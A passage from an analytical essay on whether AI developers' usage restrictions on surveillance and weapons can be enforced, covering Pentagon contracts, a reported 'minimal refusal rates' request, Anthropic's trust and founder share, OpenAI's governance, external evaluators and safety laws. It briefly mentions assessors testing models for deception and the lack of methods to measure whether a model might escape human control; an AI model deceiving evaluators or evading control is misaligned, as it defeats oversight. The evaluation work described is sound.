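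Freezing the law would also preserve its gaps. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, said that every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years came with a legal memo stating that the programme complied with these same authorities.

Finally, OpenAI says it "could terminate" the contract if the Pentagon violated it. Because OpenAI runs the service, it could probably enforce a termination, whereas Anthropic could not switch off a model it had already delivered. The Pentagon said it feared Anthropic having this kind of control, which OpenAI advertises as a safeguard. But a right to terminate doesn't oblige OpenAI to use it. OpenAI would first have to learn of a violation and show that the conditional wording covered it, then decide to give up the revenue and risk the treatment Anthropic received.

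In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, which he repeated without conditions. Either the agreement's unpublished pages contain unconditional bans, or Evans left out the conditions.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a contract amendment numbered P00003 requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

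The dispute is over whether OpenAI agreed to this, not whether the Pentagon asked for it. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of P00003 that day. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the files it received carries a draft label. When The Intercept asked about P00003, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the file was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, without giving a date.

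OpenAI says it rejected the language and "has never agreed" to it. The Pentagon says only that the phrase doesn't appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would still be true if an earlier contract had contained it and had since been replaced. The 27 February amendment has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it.

A mix-up over drafts is plausible. OpenAI's denial is categorical, and releasing one document could disprove it, so lying would be a considerable risk. Still, the government corrected its own confirmation without producing the contract that would justify the correction. The Intercept is not neutral, since it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it disclosed the lawsuit and quoted the denials.

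The phrase could mean two things. A model with a low refusal rate may answer legitimate questions that a civilian model would reject, as Anthropic's Claude Gov does with classified documents, or it may refuse almost nothing. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". The surviving text doesn't settle this because it doesn't specify which requests the model should stop refusing. A clause requiring fewer than 2% refusals on a fixed list of authorised tasks would be much less worrying than one requiring few refusals in general.

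### Google, xAI and the companies that followed

Google extended its Pentagon contract to classified networks on 27 April, for "any lawful government purpose". According to a sentence of the contract quoted by The Next Web, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The sentence also mentions target selection, which makes it broader than OpenAI's clause in that respect. But "should not" normally expresses an expectation, whereas "shall not" would create a duty. Read literally, the sentence might even allow mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight.

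Google also gave up much of the technical control that OpenAI relies on. It can't veto the government's use of its models and must adjust their safety settings and filters on request, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", as quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). He seems to be right, because the reported terms keep the wording of both red lines but place no clear duty on the Pentagon and give Google little power to refuse.

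Less is known about xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. It reached a deal for classified systems in February, shortly before OpenAI did, but none of the agreement's wording is public. Tech Brew's *The Pentagon challenges AI ethics* reported that month that a senior official expected xAI, Google and OpenAI all to accept "all lawful purposes". The files that The Intercept obtained contain no oversight section for xAI or Google, but the outlet was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, which may include one.

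On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. It mentions no restriction beyond lawfulness, and neither does the opening of Oracle's (2026) parallel announcement. Individual contracts may still contain other restrictions, as OpenAI's does, even though the War Department's announcement doesn't mention them.

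Warren asked Hegseth for all eight contracts and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of these companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. The answer would help show whether the Pentagon objected to the red lines themselves or to Anthropic.

Anthropic's own earlier contract was not especially strict about military work. The Intercept reported that the July 2025 agreements with all four developers referred to refining models for areas such as intelligence analysis and "autonomous systems". That phrase covers unarmed vehicles as well as weapons, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's red line, but it shows how narrow the line was.

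### Is "lawful use" now a standard term?

Hegseth's order of January 2026 required an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services, and the May announcement applied some version of it to eight suppliers. Civilian agencies came close to adopting the term and then backed away.

In March, the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which would have given agencies an irrevocable licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also have barred systems from refusing to answer because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A usage policy that goes beyond the law is discretionary, so the clause would have made most of Anthropic's policy ineffective for any agency that bought Claude under it. GSA said suppliers would not have to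 retrain a model, which left it unclear what should happen when a refusal came from training.

Industry objected, and in June GSA limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). GSA also removed the ban on policy-based refusals, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) describes its terms in some detail and does not mention the return of the broader licence or the ban.

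The final clause still favours the buyer. It overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. An agency can therefore write "any lawful use" into an individual order. If an order accepts the supplier's usage policy and the clause doesn't conflict with it, the policy's restrictions should still apply.

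GSA requires suppliers to tell the government within seven days if a change materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. This requirement is almost the opposite of the request for minimal refusals. Some government buyers evidently want to know when a model becomes more compliant, perhaps because an employee can misuse it or an agent can make an expensive mistake.

### Rewriting the weapons clause

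OpenAI's weapons clause could be much more precise without giving the company a say in military operations. As published, it says that the Pentagon will not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where another rule requires human control. An invented replacement might read:

1. The system must not choose a person, or a building or vehicle with people in it, as a target, or send such a target to a weapon, until an officer has approved that target.
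2. The officer must be the commander with legal authority to order the attack, or a deputy whom the commander has named in writing. The supplier takes no part in the decision.
3. The Department must record each target the system proposes, the evidence it showed, the officer's decision and the time the officer took. Every quarter, the Department's Inspector General must check 200 attacks, drawn at random from the weapons' own firing records, and tell Congress and the supplier how many used a target from the system without approval.
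4. If any did, the Department must stop using the system for targeting within 24 hours, until the Inspector General confirms that it has fixed the cause. After a second such finding within a year, the supplier must withdraw the system from targeting but continue its other services.

The first paragraph replaces "independently" with an act an investigator can look for. It applies regardless of Pentagon policy, so a new directive can't change it. It also covers a cloud model that sends coordinates to an ordinary missile.

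The second paragraph addresses the Pentagon's fairest complaint about Anthropic, because a commander never has to call a software company. An air-defence system could still shoot down an incoming missile in seconds, since no one is inside it. The system could not fire on a crewed boat without approval, however fast the boat approached. The Pentagon might consider that too dangerous, but it would then be objecting to the red line itself and no longer to vague drafting.

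The redraft's evidence requirements build on GSA's March draft, which required systems to keep an audit trail of their decision points and sources. Much of the material would be classified, so the Inspector General reads the records. The review starts from the weapons' firing records, which makes it harder to hide an attack by leaving it out of the AI system's log. The clause sets no minimum time for approving a target, but recording the time taken would expose an officer who approved 300 targets at two seconds each.

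The last paragraph uses "must" where OpenAI's explanation uses "could", so a supplier that depends on the revenue doesn't get to decide whether a second violation is serious enough to penalize. The paragraph also withdraws one function instead of the whole service, and people are more likely to apply a limited penalty.

The sample of 200 attacks would probably catch common violations but miss rare ones. If 1% of attacks used an unapproved target, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only 0.1% did, the chance would be about 18%, and the Inspector General would have to check roughly 3,000 attacks to raise it to 95%.

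## What inside a company can hold it to its promises?

A well-drafted clause offers no protection if the developer's managers agree to delete it. Directors, shareholders, review committees and employees can sometimes stop them if they find out in time and have the power to object.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has an unusual body for holding it to its promises, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company describes the trust in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. The trustees hold a single special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board but gives them no part of the profits.

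Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that four of the trust's five seats were filled in October. The trustees were the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says it designed the trust to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. This is the trust's best feature, because a trustee loses no money when Anthropic turns down a $200 million contract.

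But the trustees have no say over individual contracts, such as one that would let a government agency analyse citizens' records in bulk. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. A *Wall Street Journal* article, republished by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reports that the trust can block important decisions, but under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

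The trustees might not hear about the contract. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the company's charter, as it stood in early October, required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain events, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. A contract that only loosened a usage restriction would probably not require notice. If the trustees learned of it from a newspaper, they could replace directors until the board ordered managers to cancel the deal. Replacing directors would be a drastic response to one clause, and the agency would be using the model in the meantime.

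The trustees' majority on the board has also been fragile. They fill four of the board's seven seats, but they did not appoint their fourth director, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis, until 14 April 2026. Another of their directors resigned in May, and they had not replaced him by 7 October. That left their appointees with three of the six occupied seats, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. Their appointees had therefore been a majority of the sitting directors for at most seven weeks, and were not a majority in February, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and dropped its promise to pause development.

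Outsiders have long disagreed about who can overrule the trust. Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's design without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise over time. A critic replied in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The writer loops found nothing in the charter that would let anyone override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished.

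Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, outside investors can't abolish the trust by themselves, but the founders and employees, who know the company best and own a good deal of its stock, can do so together.

No public record shows the trustees using their power against a commercial interest. Anthropic lost business when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but according to the court record, Amodei and the company's negotiators made that decision.

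### The founders' controlling share

Anthropic's seven co-founders will have a separate form of control through a company they own together, the Founder LLC. Just before the public offering closes, Anthropic will issue it one "Class F" share. That share will carry 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trustees don't choose. Everyone who buys ordinary shares will divide the other 49.9%, and issuing more shares won't change the split.

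If a pension fund proposed a resolution asking Anthropic to accept any lawful government contract, the founders could defeat it even with every other shareholder voting for it. But if the founders wanted to accept such contracts, the other shareholders could not outvote them. The Class F share protects Anthropic's promises from investors but not from the founders, two of whom run the company.

Most of the founders also have to agree. If they don't, the LLC must divide its votes in the same proportions as the public shareholders do, according to Lichtenberg. A serious disagreement over a red line could therefore let investors decide.

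The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report on an early copy of the filing, reports that successors also count towards the minimum, so the arrangement might outlast the founders. After the arrangement ends, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, also from Reuters. New investors would then need several elections to replace the board.

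This structure removes much of the pressure from other investors, but the founders still have their own money at stake. According to Lichtenberg, each founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares, and 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. Each founder therefore owns roughly 1.4%, worth about $21 billion at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. A restriction that lowered Anthropic's value by 1% would cost each of them about $210 million.

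The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would reduce that personal loss to about $42 million. But a founder who cares about the charities receiving the donations would still want the shares to be worth more.

In the filing, Anthropic warns investors that its decisions may hurt its financial performance, citing its limited release of the Mythos Preview model and its choice not to build image and video generators. These choices probably cost it some revenue. But Anthropic said it skipped image generation to save computing power for research and safety priorities, and an ordinary company might have made the same choice to stay focused. Managers made both decisions before the Class F share existed, so the share has no track record.

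### OpenAI's nonprofit

In November 2023, directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). The board took Altman back within days, and the safety-focused directors lost their seats. The board had the legal authority to fire him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff.

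The dispute wasn't about a usage restriction. The directors also explained themselves poorly, and better-prepared ones might have lasted longer. Still, any board enforcing a promise that costs the company money has to consider whether employees and business partners will stay.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove directors of the business. It also received a stake of about 26%, so it profits from the growth of the company it supervises. At the time, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI agreed with state officials that its directors would put the mission before profit on safety and security questions, and that a safety committee could halt the release of a model. A contract clause about surveillance may not count as a safety question, though, and there is no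 public record of the Foundation or the committee refusing a customer.

Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company that kept an independent board after Unilever bought it. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states then withdrew almost $1 billion in pension investments from Unilever. One critic told Fortune that Ben & Jerry's board members "could do whatever they wanted" regardless of the damage to the parent company.

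Ben & Jerry's independent board upheld an expensive restriction on where the ice cream could be sold. Unilever, which owned the brand, eventually got around it by selling the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling the ice cream in the restricted area. An AI developer could similarly get around a red line by licensing its model to a contractor whose customer terms omit it.

### What public benefit status requires

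Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, as is OpenAI's business. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity."

This duty doesn't require any particular restriction. One director might think humanity benefits if Anthropic refuses to help with mass surveillance, and another might think it benefits if democracies have the best intelligence tools. Both could sincerely claim to have balanced the three interests. Delaware's statute protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person could approve.

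Only shareholders can sue over the balance. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Shares worth $2 million would be a tiny stake in Anthropic, so a campaigning investment fund could easily qualify. The man tracked by the private investigation firm could sue only if he owned that much stock. Even then, a judge would review how the directors reached their decision, not whether they had kept a promise to him.

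The status is more useful to directors who want to keep a promise. If investors sued Anthropic for rejecting a profitable contract, the directors could cite their duty to consider other people. Ordinary companies can also turn down business for many reasons, so the advantage is modest.

A company can give up its benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI, which held that status under Nevada law, dropped it in 2024, though few people knew until the following year. Anthropic has made its own obligation somewhat harder to escape. KSL reports that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if someone outside the trust obtained the trust's special share.

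### Board votes, change logs and review teams

Most changes to a usage policy are too small for trustees or shareholders to consider, so company procedure matters more. Anthropic's 2024 safety framework required the board to approve amendments after consulting the trust, and the company to publish the new text and a change log before an amendment took effect. The company presumably followed this procedure when it rewrote the framework in February 2026, but it still removed the promise to pause.

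Requiring board approval makes it harder for managers to make a change secretly, because they have to explain it to directors who may ask for evidence. It does little to stop a change the directors want. Anthropic's 2024 framework also set no minimum notice period, so the company could have published an amendment an hour before it took effect. A month's notice would give employees and customers time to find problems, but it helps only if someone at the company has to consider their objections.

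A change log includes only what the company chooses to record. OpenAI's log did not mention that the company had ended its ban on military use. A log should reproduce the old and new text side by side, which would take a developer a few minutes.

Companies can reduce the pressure to grant exceptions by keeping sales staff out of the decision. A bank does this when the employee who brings in a borrower can't approve the loan. For an ordinary customer, a developer could give the decision to a safety official whose pay doesn't depend on the sale. It is harder to keep the decision separate from the sale in the largest deals, because the chief executive often negotiates them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally exchanged contract language with the Pentagon while being responsible for the company's revenue. A safety official who reports to the chief executive is poorly placed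 to overrule such a deal, so the decision should go to directors who don't work for the company.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that could take on this work. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trustees appear to have appointed both. Reuters' report, as published by KSL, doesn't mention the committee having any power to reject a contract. Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating and governance committee, and the company is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

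At least once, a developer has lost military work because of internal review, when Google's ethics reviewers did not approve the drone-swarm software. Reviewers can evidently affect what a company does when managers let them.

Managers can also deny a review team resources or close it. In 2023, OpenAI created a team to work on controlling very capable AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, one saying publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Commercial projects had competed with the team for the same computers, though no customer had asked OpenAI to close it.

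### What employees can do

Employees have probably won more than any of these formal bodies. In 2018, thousands of Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published its pledge on weapons. Employees had won a red line that lasted more than six years, but they had no power to stop management from dropping it.

At Microsoft, employees' concerns helped prompt a review of the work for Israel, but the company cut off services only after journalists published evidence. Microsoft afterwards added an anonymous reporting channel. Anthropic's 2024 safety framework provided a similar channel for reporting breaches of the framework. Such channels cost little, but the reports go to the company whose contract may be at risk, and outsiders seldom learn what happened to them.

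Former employees can speak more freely if their contracts allow it. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. After the terms became public in May 2024 and caused an outcry, OpenAI dropped them and released former staff from the obligation. This is one of the clearer cases of pressure changing a company's behaviour, and the change made later warnings more likely.

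In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic's challenge in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Their employers compete with Anthropic and stood to gain from its exclusion, which makes the employees' support more persuasive than Anthropic's own arguments. But theirs was one of about a dozen supporting briefs that month, including others from retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians.

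The brief had little visible effect. Anthropic lost in that court, and Google signed its classified-network agreement with the Pentagon 45 days after the employees filed. OpenAI had already strengthened its surveillance clause by then. It later consulted staff on its July principles, but the principles loosened its red lines in places.

Employee pressure can also work against a safety promise. OpenAI's staff defeated the board in 2023, and the shares employees held may have been part of the reason. An employee with stock in a company preparing to go public has a financial reason to want large contracts and avoid a public dispute. Employees' threats to resign may also become less effective. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI take over improving AI. If that plan succeeds, the company will depend less on the researchers who might leave.

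### How the mechanisms compare

The table scores each mechanism on how much it makes a usage restriction specific, observable, damaging to break, hard to amend and judged by someone else.

| Mechanism | Specific | Observable | Costly to break | Hard to amend | Judged by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | No: it protects a general mission | Partly: appointments are public | Partly: directors can lose their seats | Partly: founders and employees can apparently overrule it | Mostly: trustees have no financial stake |
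| Founders' controlling share | No | Partly: shareholder votes are public | No penalty for the founders | Yes for investors, no for the founders | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | No | Partly: appointments are public | Partly: it can remove directors | Partly: state officials are involved | Partly: its directors overlap with the company's |
| Public benefit status | No | Hardly: directors weigh interests in private | Hardly: a lawsuit would be difficult to win | Partly: shareholders can vote to end it | Yes, by a court that gives directors wide latitude |
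| Board approval and change logs | Yes, if the written rule is | Yes for policies, no for exceptions | No | No: the same board can change the procedure | No |
| Separate approvers and safety teams | Yes, if they apply a written rule | Rarely | No | No: managers can reorganise them | Partly: they still work for the company |
| Employee pressure | Sometimes | Only what staff can see | Yes, if many would leave | Yes: managers can't vote it away | Partly: many own shares |

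None of the mechanisms passes all five tests, and combining them helps only if one covers another's weakness. A company with a trust and a change log could still make a secret exception without the trustees or the public knowing. Combining the trust with a way for employees to report such exceptions directly to the trustees would help much more.

### Who should be able to change a promise

The people who make a promise usually keep the power to change it. Anthropic can rewrite its usage policy, and OpenAI can reinterpret its principles. The founders' controlling share also makes Anthropic's leaders harder to remove if they weaken a red line. Critics can reasonably ask whether such promises are a constraint at all.

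Companies still need a way to correct their rules, as Anthropic did with its ban on political advocacy and the refusals that hampered the CDC. Nobody can foresee every use of an agent that can work for days. A developer that made its entire usage policy permanent would harm many honest customers, and would probably publish a much vaguer one to avoid being trapped by it.

This is a good reason to let someone amend a rule, but it needn't be the person under pressure to sell. Managers could keep control of ordinary restrictions and lose the power to waive the few that the company calls red lines. Anthropic could do this by adding a provision to its charter, which already requires notice to the trustees before certain events. An invented version might read:

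1. The company must not sign or amend a contract that permits a use on its published list of red lines unless four of the five trustees consent in writing.
2. The company must give the trustees the proposed wording at least 30 days in advance. They may shorten this period in an emergency.
3. Removing a red line from the list, or changing its definition, requires the same consent.
4. Within 90 days of consenting, the trustees must publish the change or a description of the exception. They may leave out the customer's name and classified details.

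The third paragraph prevents managers from redefining "human oversight" to include a two-second click. The trustees could still correct a red line that turned out to be harmful. Anthropic would have to give some of them security clearances and keep all the seats filled, since with even one vacancy the remaining four would have to be unanimous. The provision would also have to survive a vote by the founders and employees, if they can overrule the trust.

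The chief executive could then truthfully tell a customer that he has no authority to agree, like the house buyer in Schelling's example who deliberately limits his own options. A private customer might accept that and negotiate over other terms. The Pentagon might see five unelected trustees with a veto over how it uses a lawful product. After the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, it could cite the provision as evidence of a supply chain risk.

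## Can auditors, courts and laws hold a developer to its promises?

Outsiders can at least check whether developers have done what they promised. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that the 16 companies followed through.

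They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The companies averaged 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero. The study gives two averages for that commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one fits its breakdown by company.

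Fifteen companies, all except Apple, had published what their models should not be used for. But only Google and Inflection earned the point for showing publicly that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, which normally enforce such rules.

A company could score zero without breaking its promise, because the researchers gave a point only for public evidence and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. High scores can mislead too. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, largely because companies that made no such models got full marks. The study also can't separate what companies did because of the commitments from what they would have done anyway.

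The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, and the highest overall grade was a C+. The grades cover safety practices in general, so they can't show whether companies have become better at keeping their 2023 promises.

### The White House Accord

Wang and colleagues criticized the 2023 commitments as vague and lacking any way to monitor them. The next set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, fixes part of this. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

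The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. Each must form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in January they are due to set minimum standards for their controls and hold board reviews. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

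Oddly, the companies must hire auditors a month before they agree on the standards the auditors will apply. The auditors will assess the safety of the models, and nothing in the published schedule would stop a company from passing its audit while exempting every large customer that asked from its usage restrictions.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. He oversees the intelligence agencies, some of which use these companies' models, so he collects the promises while also representing customers who may want looser terms. The administration might later make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and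 industry accord*).

### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

Two of the signatories have already given outsiders access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, had begun this work.

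The six METR employees on the team use Anthropic's equipment and offices and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories it set in advance, and it decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material.

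METR used that right almost immediately. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

A committee of the British parliament then asked about the redactions. In a letter on 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK office, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote. Legislators therefore have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, although METR says much of it could be interpreted in more than one way.

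Still, METR has published a finding that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had the same data as Anthropic and interpreted it differently. Anthropic's safety framework leaves that question to Anthropic, and METR could publish its disagreement but could not make the company change its answer.

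The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks this makes METR no check at all. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners who work inside banks, but Anthropic can remove the team, which a bank can't do to its examiners. Gyges also cites relationships that might require an accountant to give up an audit. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

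The criticism of METR's authority seems right. The criticism of its independence seems weaker, because METR was willing to publish the finding about the threshold, though one finding is limited evidence.

There is a similar financial concern about Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic is paying to evaluate it. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they evaluate, and that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help other businesses adopt Claude, so it would lose future sales if customers came to distrust Claude. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators.

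### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered Amodei's pledge with a similar one. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has different terms. The table compares Transluce's and Apollo's terms with METR's terms at Anthropic. It draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the extracts from Apollo's terms in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

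| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, by Amodei's promise | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk staff | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models and selected tests |
| The company's control over the report | Can require redactions in set categories | Can ask for redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models |
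| What the evaluator may always disclose | That redactions exist and whether they mattered | How redactions limit its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected the result |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Employees may give Apollo leads in interviews, but Apollo is not allowed to publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way.

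One useful protection in Transluce's terms is that its unredacted report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, the committee that can halt a model's release. Transluce can also take disputes over access to that committee. Transluce's work begins only this month, so it is too early to know whether the committee will act on unfavorable findings.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz conclude that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo has since complained that OpenAI narrowed Apollo's work further. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". OpenAI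 calls this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at another group, Nightingale, warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the full agreement. But Apollo could complain publicly only because it had insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work. That right is more important than it seems, because without it a company could quietly narrow an audit and still present it as complete.

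### Nobody is checking the customers

None of these assignments appears to cover how customers use the models. OpenAI says its first assessments concern models "during training and internal use". Transluce will study how well OpenAI tests for deception and similar behaviour, and METR's November reports on Anthropic deal with automated research. An evaluator could finish any of this work without learning whether a private investigation firm uses Claude to follow people, or whether a government agency has received an exception.

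Starting with the models makes sense. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise before release, when a company is training a model or using it internally. Tests on the finished product would miss them.

However, usage restrictions would be easier to audit than AI safety in one respect, because an auditor needs no new methods to check whether a contract contains a surveillance clause. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor of usage restrictions could read every government contract, compare each with the published policy, and count the exceptions. The auditor could also sample 100 of the alarms that a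 developer closed without action and check whether the staff had good reasons.

Such an auditor, like the developer, would have a limited view of how the models are used on Amazon Bedrock and classified networks. The contracts would still be worth reading, because a secret exception leaves a written record at the company even when the use it permits leaves none there.

### What the safety laws require

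Several laws now oblige developers to publish safety frameworks, and one will soon require audits.

| Law | Main duties | Treatment of usage restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Developers must publish general restrictions on use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Mainly concerns frameworks |
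| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to the other two, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Mainly concerns frameworks |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Document the model; assess and reduce severe risks if it is among the most capable | Developers must document their usage policies and pass them on to companies that build on the model |

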